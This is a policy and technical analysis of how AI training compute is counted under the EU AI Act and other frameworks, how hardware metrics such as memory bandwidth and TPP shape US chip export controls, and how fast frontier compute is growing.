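All four rules give equal weight to every operation they count. The writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argue that this understates the capabilities of models with a lot of reasoning training. Their main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which they take to be the same model with extra reasoning training and more time to think before it answers. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. The writers think the extra training probably took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of further pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

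The scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues supports the last point, since 10 per cent more compute lowers the loss by only about 0.5 per cent. The other figures are weaker evidence. According to a footnote, o1-high may not derive from GPT-4o, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute it took, so both the link to GPT-4o and the compute figure are best guesses. o1-high also used more compute both in training and when answering, and the scores do not show how much each contributed.

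DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better example because more is known about it. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10 per cent to 71 per cent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. But competition mathematics is close to ideal for reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. The Scale AI employee whom Kantrowitz quotes sees only some generalisation to other tasks, with "fundamental limitations". The claim that reasoning training improves performance more per operation is convincing for mathematics and similar tasks, but much less certain for capability in general.

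A regulator could respond by giving reinforcement learning operations extra weight. In the invented model, pre-training and reinforcement learning total 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and counting each reinforcement learning operation as 1.34 operations would be enough to pass 10^25. But nobody knows the right weight. It would vary with the task and the strength of the base model, and it would probably fall as developers used up the easy gains. An unweighted sum is crude, but a developer and a regulator can at least agree on its value.

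### Synthetic data

Synthetic data can give a model clean explanations or worked solutions that are rare on the internet, but generating it can take a lot of compute. Using the stronger model GPT-4o to generate data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25 per cent of the pre-training compute budget, although Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case.

The European Commission counts the operations used to generate private synthetic data, including those used for samples the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count, because the developer needed them to find the ten. If the hypothetical developer kept a tenth of its synthetic data and counted only that tenth, its total would drop from 1.05 × 10^25 to 9.6 × 10^24, below the threshold.

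Erben and colleagues would exclude all compute used to generate reusable synthetic data from a model's total. They argue that making a data set is more like collecting data than like training, because the data set remains useful after the training run and can train other models. They also see practical problems. Someone inspecting a data set may not be able to identify the synthetic parts or the model that generated them. Filtering makes the compute per sample hard to define, since the same finished sample may come from a batch of ten or a batch of a hundred. UltraFeedback, a data set for teaching models which answers people prefer, drew on 17 models, and many of their developers never disclosed the compute used to train them.

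These are good reasons to expect poor figures, but they do not show that the compute is irrelevant to capability. They also conflict with the recital, which explicitly mentions synthetic data generation, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. The Commission's position fits the Act better, but it exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because such data may be indistinguishable from other public text. A developer just over the threshold could apparently publish its data set and subtract the compute used to generate it, without changing the model.

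A developer that buys private synthetic data needs the supplier's records to count the operations used to generate it. The supplier may not have those records if it used a closed model over the internet. Erben and colleagues warn against treating data made in-house differently from data bought elsewhere. The Commission's rule formally treats them the same, but only a developer that makes its own data can easily comply.

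It is also becoming less clear what counts as synthetic data. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used models to generate entire practice environments for its Kimi K2 model, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Other developers use models to filter existing text or to add reasoning steps to it. The Commission's general rule seems to cover such work if it improves the final model, but the annex gives no example of how to count it.

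Epoch AI's compute estimates include pre-training and post-training but exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data. This convention is reasonable for tracking a trend, but the figure for a given model may differ from the one the AI Act requires. If developers devote a larger share of their compute to synthetic data, the estimates will also understate the growth that forecasters are trying to measure.

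### Distillation from a larger teacher

In distillation, a smaller student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities are more informative than ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of Google's language model BERT with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. Meta also used distillation to train the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth.

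The European Commission excludes the teacher's training from a distilled model's total. DistilBERT performs slightly worse than BERT, its teacher. Its total would be 3 per cent of BERT's under the Commission's rule and 103 per cent if the teacher's training were included, and neither number is a sensible measure of what DistilBERT can do. Including the teacher would also count the same training run again for every student, so a company with one large teacher and ten small students would appear to have trained ten large models.

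Leaving a teacher model's compute out of its students' totals is more troubling when the developer keeps the teacher internal. A developer that releases the teacher has to count that compute anyway. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so an internal teacher may never be subject to the threshold, even though the developer can release students with much of its ability.

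Running the teacher also takes compute, which the annex does not list among its exclusions. If the student has N active parameters and trains on D tokens, a teacher with 3N active parameters that processes every token does 2 × 3N × D = 6ND operations, as many as the student's own training. Under the Commission's general rule, these operations should count because they contribute to what the student learns.

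Erben and colleagues count them too, but their reason is questionable. They describe the teacher's probabilities as inputs that depend on the student's current state. That is true if the teacher comments on text the student has just written. But if the teacher processes a fixed body of text, its probabilities are the same for every student, and a developer could store and reuse them. By the logic of R1, they would then be reusable data and would not count towards the total. Erben and colleagues list distillation among the open questions.

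### Reward models

A reward model is useful where no simple program can check an answer. It learns from examples of better and worse responses, then scores new ones during reinforcement learning. Training one can require generating millions of responses. The quality of the scores limits what the main model can learn. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

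The European Commission leaves out the compute used to train a reward model. It does not exempt the compute used to run one, so that compute presumably counts under the general rule. Erben and colleagues treat a scoring model that no longer changes the same way, but they count the training of both models if the scoring model and the model it scores keep improving each other during training.

The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the treatment of synthetic data. A developer that uses 10^24 FLOP to generate private text for a model must count it, but one that uses 10^24 FLOP to train a better reward model need not, even though both are using compute to improve the model. A developer near the threshold therefore has a reason to train the reward model instead, and Erben and colleagues expect any fixed definition to encourage this kind of choice.

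Some techniques of this kind use little compute. In one step of training its open model Tülu 405B, the research institute AI2 used pairs of good and bad answers and a method that needs no separate reward model during training. Erben and colleagues estimate that this step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, against 4 × 10^25 for the original training. It raised the average score across a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2 with about 1/80,000 of the original compute, too little to register under any plausible threshold. Erben and colleagues would still let the regulator ask about such a step if it added a dangerous ability.

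### Merged and reused weights

A developer can average the weights of several models into one, or start a new model from an old one's weights. In both cases the earlier training contributes directly to the new model, and the European Commission counts it. The main danger is counting shared training twice. Suppose a developer merges two specialised models that share a base. The base took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each model had another 10^24 FLOP of its own training. Adding the two models' totals gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, but the developer performed only 1.0 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add the separate training of each model. The Commission's annex doesn't state this rule, but it is the only reading that makes the total equal the computation performed.

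If a developer assembles ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into a mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest instead of adding up all ten, so the total is 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. They reason that such a model mostly draws on abilities its parts already had. They acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Frontier Model Forum has a simpler test, which counts the compute of all the parts if the developer trains them further as one system and treats them as separate models if they never train together.

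Companies already commonly build on other companies' models. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model that the company made by training Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, with more reinforcement learning. Kimi K3 had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning for coding. Cognition's training raised the score on its own benchmark, FrontierCode, from 44.2 to 50.0 per cent, and on another coding test, DeepSWE, from 68.5 to 73.0. Counting only Cognition's operations would make SWE-2 seem to have needed very little computation for its ability.

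SB 53 defines a model's total compute fairly well, because it includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. However, a company that builds on someone else's weights may not know how much compute went into them. The European Commission has a separate one-third rule for when a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties.

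### Failed experiments

The Commission, the JRC study and the Frontier Model Forum all leave out failed experiments. The Commission excludes compute that improved the model only through lessons people learned from it, such as an exploratory project that leads to a better training method or a failed attempt at generating synthetic data. It does count compute used to generate samples that were discarded from a successful attempt. Failed and successful attempts will sometimes be hard to tell apart, for instance when a developer abandons most of a data set and keeps a small part.

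The same annex excludes tests that only diagnose a model, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Erben and colleagues advise against also exempting safety training, because it is hard to separate from training that improves capability.

Leaving experiments out makes sense when measuring the compute for one model. Their lessons also inform later models and reach other companies through publications and staff who change jobs, so there is no fair way to assign their compute to a single model. But the omitted amount is large, since final training runs account for less than half of what developers spend on compute for R&D, according to the title of Epoch AI's post on research and development spending. An estimate of what it takes to produce a frontier model for the first time therefore has to include experiments, though an estimate of what it would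 take to repeat the training can leave them out.

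## Which hardware measures matter besides operations per second?

A chip reaches its peak FLOP/s only if the data its arithmetic units need is always ready, and often it is not. *Transformative AI and Compute* divides a computer into logic, which does the operations; memory, which stores the data; and interconnect, which moves it. If data arrives too slowly, the logic sits idle, and making it faster doesn't help. A chip with a lower peak can therefore finish some jobs sooner than one with a higher peak.

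### Memory and interconnect

Memory capacity is the number of bytes a chip can hold close to its arithmetic units. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes (GB). An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs 11 of them to hold its parameters. It needs six H200s, a later version with 141 GB. Training requires several times more memory, because the chips also have to store intermediate results and the adjustments to each parameter. A developer can move some of this data to slower memory elsewhere, but Heim warns that training then usually becomes impractically slow.

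Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its own memory, in bytes per second. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which it can exchange data with other chips, which is much lower. An A100 reads its own memory at about 2 terabytes per second (TB/s). Heim's appendix to *Transformative AI and Compute* lists its rate of exchange with other A100s as up to 600 GB/s over Nvidia's special links and 64 GB/s over a standard connection. This slower exchange between chips is one reason ten chips that each peak at 10 trillion FLOP/s do not reach 100 trillion FLOP/s together.

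### The roofline model

Engineers combine arithmetic and memory limits in the roofline model:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (operations per byte × memory bandwidth)

The number of operations a chip performs per byte moved from memory depends on the job. The attainable rate rises in proportion to this number until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. It levels off when the operations per byte equal the peak rate divided by the memory bandwidth. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so the rate levels off at about 295 operations per byte.

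Generating text for a single user uses only a small fraction of an H100's peak operations per second. For each new token, the chip reads every parameter once and does about two operations with it. At two bytes per parameter, that is about one operation per byte, so the H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s limits it to about 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, a third of one per cent of its peak. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB, which the chip can read about 56 times a second, so the user gets at most about 56 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic units are.

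An operator can raise the number of operations per byte by serving many users at once, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. Serving 100 users gives roughly 100 operations per byte, and about 300 users would bring the H100 to its peak operations per second. Reaching that peak is harder in practice because attention also needs stored results from each user's own conversation, which other users can't share. In long conversations, these results fill the memory and take up bandwidth.

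Training is different because the chip processes thousands of tokens together. Multiplying two square matrices of width n takes about 2n³ operations. In 16 bits, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6n² bytes, so the chip performs about n/3 operations per byte. At Llama 3.1 405B's width of 16,384, that is about 5,500, far above the H100's corner. The large multiplications in training can therefore run near the peak rate, and much of the lost time comes from smaller steps and waiting for other chips.

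The manufacturers' datasheets give these figures for some important chips:

| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte needed for peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 80 GB | 2.04 TB/s | 153 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 295 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 37 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 206 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 256 GB | 6.0 TB/s | 217 |
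| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 180 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 281 |

Nvidia's H20, launched in late 2023 for the Chinese market, has 15 per cent of the H100's peak rate but more memory and more bandwidth. Under the roofline model, it would generate 67 tokens a second for a single user on the 30-billion-parameter model, against the H100's 56. The H20 is faster on jobs that do fewer than about 44 operations per byte. On jobs that do 300 or more, which include most of training, the H100 is nearly seven times as fast.

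Descriptions of the H20 based on peak rates are therefore accurate for only some uses. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* calls the H200 six times more powerful than the H20, which is fair for training. But when generating text for a single user, the H200 is only 20 per cent faster, because speed then depends on memory bandwidth.

### Operations per dollar and per watt

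Forecasters often use FLOP/s per dollar, a chip's peak rate divided by its purchase price, to estimate how much compute a given budget will buy. The measure ignores memory, utilisation, and the cost of networking, cooling, electricity and staff. The price includes the seller's profit, so the figure can fall when demand is high, even if the hardware hasn't changed.

Heim thought it was fair to leave out electricity. He estimated that an A100 draws 6.5 kilowatts, uses about $6,800 of electricity a year and costs $200,000 to $300,000. Those figures fit a server with eight A100s, not a single chip, but the ratio of electricity cost to purchase price is still useful. Four years of electricity would add 9 to 14 per cent to the purchase price, which hardly matters in a forecast that spans decades. He was less sure about leaving out cooling and administration, and suggested estimating the full cost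 from cloud rental prices. An analyst would then have to subtract the cloud company's profit margin, which is hard to know.

FLOP/s per watt is a chip's peak rate divided by the power it draws. It matters because heat limits how fast a chip can run, and a fixed power supply limits how many chips a data centre can run. The measure usually leaves out the power used by cooling and the rest of the server, and like the price measure, it doesn't account for memory bandwidth. The H20 has about a quarter of the H100's FLOP/s per watt but twice its memory bandwidth per watt, so an operator who compared only FLOP/s per watt would choose the wrong chip for some kinds of inference.

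Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that performance per dollar was rising by around 30 per cent a year. Performance per watt seems to have risen at a similar rate. According to Nvidia's datasheets, it went from 0.78 trillion FLOP/s for the A100 of 2020 to 2.25 trillion for the B200 of 2024, both at 16-bit precision. At 30 per cent a year, both measures double in a little over two and a half years. Analysts have to use the same number format throughout, because a switch from 16 to 8 bits would look like an improvement in the hardware.

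### Measuring whole jobs

Another approach is to time the hardware on a specific task. Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures how fast a computer can follow the links in a very large network of connected items. This task takes little arithmetic and a lot of communication, so TEPS shows weaknesses that peak FLOP/s doesn't. The Graph500 list ranks supercomputers by TEPS.

In 2015, AI Impacts estimated how much communication goes on in a human brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS), and guessed that equivalent hardware would cost less than $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years. Forecasters have not used TEPS much since. Following links at random is a poor model of a neural network's workload, which is mostly large, regular multiplications, and nobody knows whether matching the brain's communication would be enough to match its abilities.

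MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons, is closer to real AI work. Its training benchmarks measure how long a system takes to train a particular model to a particular quality, which reflects memory, interconnect, utilisation and software. Heim proposed using the results to track hardware progress on real workloads and to learn about closed systems such as Google's AI chips.

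MLPerf results would be hard to use for long-run forecasting. Manufacturers choose which systems to enter and tune them carefully, so the times show what experts can achieve rather than what a typical developer gets. Entries also use different numbers of chips, and the benchmark models change as the field advances. In 2025 MLCommons replaced its GPT-3 test with one based on Llama 3.1 405B, so results from before and after the change are not directly comparable. No well-known forecast of transformative AI seems to use MLPerf times. FLOP/s per dollar remains the usual choice, mainly because its data go back much further.

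### How US export controls measure a chip

Legislators have struggled with hardware metrics since long before modern AI. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why the US government dropped CTP, an earlier measure, from its export controls. CTP gave cheap computers built from ordinary processors scores similar to those of specialised high-end machines, which officials considered far more important for national security.

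The first controls on AI chips had a similar problem. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced them in October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The main control covered only chips that exceeded a limit on arithmetic speed and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, whose links run at 400 GB/s instead of the H100's 900. DeepSeek-AI still reached a normal utilisation when it trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, so the slower links did not prevent efficient training.

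A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect test and introduced a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations, a multiplication followed by an addition. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip reaches 4,800 TPP with 600 trillion operations per second in 8 bits or 300 trillion in 16. If a chip's TPP differs between number formats, the exporter must use the highest value. Nvidia often advertises rates that assume many of the numbers are zero, but these do not count toward TPP.

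TPP's formula includes bit length, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, unlike in the European Commission's rule for training compute. The difference makes sense because the bureau is rating chips rather than models. Without bit length, the same chip would score twice as high in 8 bits as in 16.

The bureau also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres (counting only silicon made with newer kinds of transistor). The strictest control applies to a chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The density test is meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a density of about 19. If Nvidia cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP just under 4,000,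 which is below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be about 19, so the control would still apply.

A second, milder tier covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92. The H20 falls just short of both sets of criteria. Its TPP is 2,368, and its density is only 2.9 because it uses a full-size piece of silicon, about 814 square millimetres. The formulas don't include bandwidth, so Nvidia could give the H20 more than the H100 had.

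Two chips with the same measurements can differ in legal status, because the controls also depend on how a company sells its chips. Chips under 4,800 TPP are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres.

### Bandwidth enters the law

The US government closed this gap in stages. In December 2024 it began to control high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory that sit beside the processor in most AI chips, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains. This made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own equivalents, but did not restrict finished H20s.

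In an April 2025 filing, Nvidia (2025) disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". AMD's MI308 needed one too. The threshold was strange because it was defined by reference to a product, and the word "combination" left it unclear how to judge a chip with slightly less memory bandwidth and slightly more interconnect bandwidth. Because of the requirement, Nvidia (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

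The government's stated concern was that the chips might end up in supercomputers, and there was some reason to think they were useful for more than inference. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Tencent had already put H20s in a facility used to train a large model, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. A company can make up for a low peak rate by buying more chips if the links between them are fast enough, and the H20's links are as fast as the H100's. Fortune (2025) reported that by late July the US had signalled it might allow H20 sales after all.

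The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced numerical limits on bandwidth in January 2026. The bureau now reviews applications to export chips to China or Macau case by case, rather than presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The bandwidth figure includes all the memory the chip can reach, unless the exporter has already counted it as interconnect, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the limit by moving memory off the package. Exporters must also report interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, although these have no limits. An independent US laboratory must check a sample from each shipment.

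Officials seem to have set the limits with existing products in mind. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts the H200 at 15,832 TPP and AMD's MI325X at 20,800, 99 per cent of the TPP limit. The B200, with a TPP of 36,000 and memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s, exceeds both the TPP and bandwidth limits.

Making H200s for export can also delay other chips, because memory is in limited supply. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, since both chips use the same memory stacks, six per H200 and eight per B200. Together, the delayed B200s would have 1.7 times the processing performance of the exported H200s, but only 1.25 times their memory bandwidth. The estimate assumes that memory makers cannot expand production, so it is an upper limit.

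The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Linked data centres count as one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the requirement can also apply to chips that are already installed, if the operator later changes who uses them. The rule also requires licences for exports to several more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions that Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) summarises.

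The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the threshold as about 750 H100s or H200s. The two chips have the same TPP, so the rule treats them as equal even though the H200 has 43 per cent more bandwidth. Reaching 12 million TPP would take about 5,070 H20s, which would have more than five times the memory bandwidth of the 758 H200s that reach the same total. H20s also seem to fall outside the chip category that the rule covers, so a data centre might not have to count them at all. A limit on remote access that ignores bandwidth is a reasonable way to restrict training but a weak way to restrict inference.

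### Heim's advice, five years on

In 2021, Heim recommended adjusting peak rates for utilisation and watching memory bandwidth more closely. He thought chips could already process data faster than their memory could supply it, so extra bandwidth alone would make them more useful.

The H200 is close to a direct test of this, since Nvidia kept the H100's peak rate and improved only the memory. If only FLOP/s mattered, the H200 would be no better than the H100. The gap between arithmetic and memory did widen sharply after Heim wrote, as the peak rate more than tripled from the A100 to the H100 while bandwidth rose by about two thirds. It stopped widening with the B200, which has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate and 2.4 times its bandwidth.

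The advice on utilisation has held up well for training, where a figure of around 40 per cent gives a decent estimate for many large runs. It works badly as a general correction, because utilisation depends on the job as much as on the chip. An H100 can reach 40 per cent of its peak FLOP/s in training but only a third of one per cent when generating text for one user. Forecasters can still estimate how large a model someone could train by multiplying peak FLOP/s by a typical utilisation, but estimates of how many copies of a finished model the same chips could run should start from memory capacity and bandwidth.

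## How fast is compute growing, and which total should be tracked?

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about threefold a year, and OpenAI's spending on research compute less than doubled between 2024 and 2025. Writers describe all three as the growth of AI compute, so readers need to know which total a growth rate refers to in order to interpret it.

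| Total | Recent estimate | Growth | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single training run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 4) | 5× a year since 2020 | Developers' papers, outside estimates |
| One company's research compute | OpenAI: about $9 billion in 2025 | 1.8× in a year, in dollars | Press reports, share prospectuses |
| One company's whole fleet | OpenAI: 1.7 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | About 4× a year | Disclosed power capacity, cloud bills |
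| World stock of AI chips | 20 million H100-equivalents sold by end of 2025 | 3.3× a year since 2022 | Chip makers' accounts, analysts' estimates |

The compute used in a single training run is the right total for legislators to track, because a compute threshold applies to one model. Research compute is a better indicator of how fast a company can find better methods. A company's chip fleet limits how many users it can serve while it trains its next model, and the world's stock of chips limits the compute available to all companies combined.

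These totals differ greatly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips could have repeated Grok 4's training in 22 hours, and OpenAI's fleet alone could have done it in eight days. At present, therefore, the number of chips one company can spare for months limits the largest run, rather than the world supply.

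### The largest single runs

In 2024 Epoch AI tentatively concluded that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Training compute for language models as a group had grown up to ninefold a year since 2017, probably because they began well behind the largest systems in other fields and caught up. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six. Over five years, that interval allows anything from a 1,000-fold to a 7,800-fold increase. The recent part of the trend is the least well supported, since Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

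A developer can increase a run's compute with more chips, better chips or a longer run. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to each of these for frontier models released after 2018. The three factors multiply, so their shares of the growth are measured on a logarithmic scale. Among the ten largest models, more chips account for about 40 per cent and longer runs for about a third, which leaves a little over a quarter for better chips. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, these shares correspond to annual growth of roughly 1.8-fold from more chips, 1.65-fold from longer runs and 1.5-fold from better chips. Utilisation may also have risen by about 10 per cent a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had figures for only 22 models.

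This partly answers Heim's question about spending and hardware. Most of the growth came from spending, because developers have to pay for extra chips and extra weeks of training. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion for the period since 2010, in which training compute grew 4.4-fold a year.

### Why GPT-5 broke the pattern

Each whole-number GPT generation used to take about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year.

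OpenAI has published neither figure, so this is a judgement about its likely choices. It starts from the high returns to reasoning training. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the methods that appeared around September 2024, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could perform equally well. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks.

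OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Post-training at that scale requires designing many practice tasks and running many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. So OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could and released the result.

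The explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only the final training runs. If a larger model wrote some of GPT-5's training text, a rule that also counts the compute used to generate that text would narrow the gap.

GPT-5 didn't set a record for training compute, so it doesn't affect a series of record-breaking runs, but it lowers a series of each company's flagship models. Even before GPT-5, the models trained with the most compute were no longer always the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant 56 times as much. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform its rivals.

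R&D compute is a better total for judging a developer's effort than the compute used to train its flagship models, although far fewer figures for it are public. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but an analyst who tracked only its flagship models would have concluded in 2025 that the company was cutting back.

Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5, once the company had learned to scale up post-training. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. But the largest run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, a 2025 model, so we can't yet check the prediction against public figures.

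### How OpenAI divides its compute

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI's compute spending was divided in 2024, using documents that OpenAI had shown to investors and that journalists had also seen. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it estimated the full research cost at $2 billion and total R&D, including training, at $5 billion.

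Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025 cost about $500 million. Most of this was probably for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. By this estimate, final training runs took about 7 per cent of OpenAI's compute spending. Inference took about a quarter, and the remaining two thirds went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

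These shares are rough. If OpenAI spread the research cost over four years, R&D would come to $7 billion, and the share spent on final runs would fall from 10 to 7 per cent. The documents also included projections for the last quarter of 2024. The inference figure presumably omits what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. If a dollar bought twice as many operations in a final run as in other research, final runs would account for 18 per cent of R&D operations.

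Final training runs also made up a minority of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies much smaller than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated the share at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, based on spending they disclosed when they sold shares to the public in early 2026. A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since it can learn from others what works, so final runs should take a larger share of its compute. MiniMax's share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and MiniMax's would be about 12 per cent without the training runs for one family of video models.

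OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Other reports agree. They put total spending at about $16 billion, and subtracting the projected $9 billion for R&D would leave about $7 billion for inference, nearly four times the 2024 figure. None of these figures separates final training runs from other research. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, so the compute missing from a list of training runs is growing quickly.

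### H100-equivalents and megawatts

Companies rarely say how many chips they use, and a count would mean little because one chip can do ten times the work of another. Epoch AI converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its maximum rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. An A100 counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents and an H20 as 0.15.

Comparing chips by their 8-bit speed has some odd effects. An H100 is twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16, but Google's TPU v4 is no faster. In Epoch AI data, a TPU v4 therefore counts as 0.14 of an H100, although its rate in 16-bit training is 0.28 of the H100's. The measure also ignores memory bandwidth, so it greatly understates how useful a fleet of H20s is for generating text.

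If a company keeps even its chip types secret, electrical power is the next best clue. Data centres need substations and cooling equipment that appear in planning documents and satellite images, and companies sometimes disclose their power capacity. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and 1.9 for 2025. With assumptions about OpenAI's mix of Nvidia chips, Epoch AI converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. By this estimate, computing capacity grew 17-fold while power grew about tenfold.

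The conversion between power and compute has to change with the hardware. OpenAI's figures imply 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1.1 in 2025, so an analyst who applied the 2023 ratio to 2025 would underestimate the company's fleet by more than 40 per cent. Analysts also need to check what a power figure includes. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the combined power demand of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An H100 draws that much without its server or cooling, so the figure probably covers only the chips.

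Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025 show how much uncertainty remains:

| Developer | Median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because both also use their chips for other things, such as recommending content or, in Google's case, serving cloud customers. The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the 16 million running worldwide. That worldwide figure assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. If the delay is two quarters, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers had half of them.

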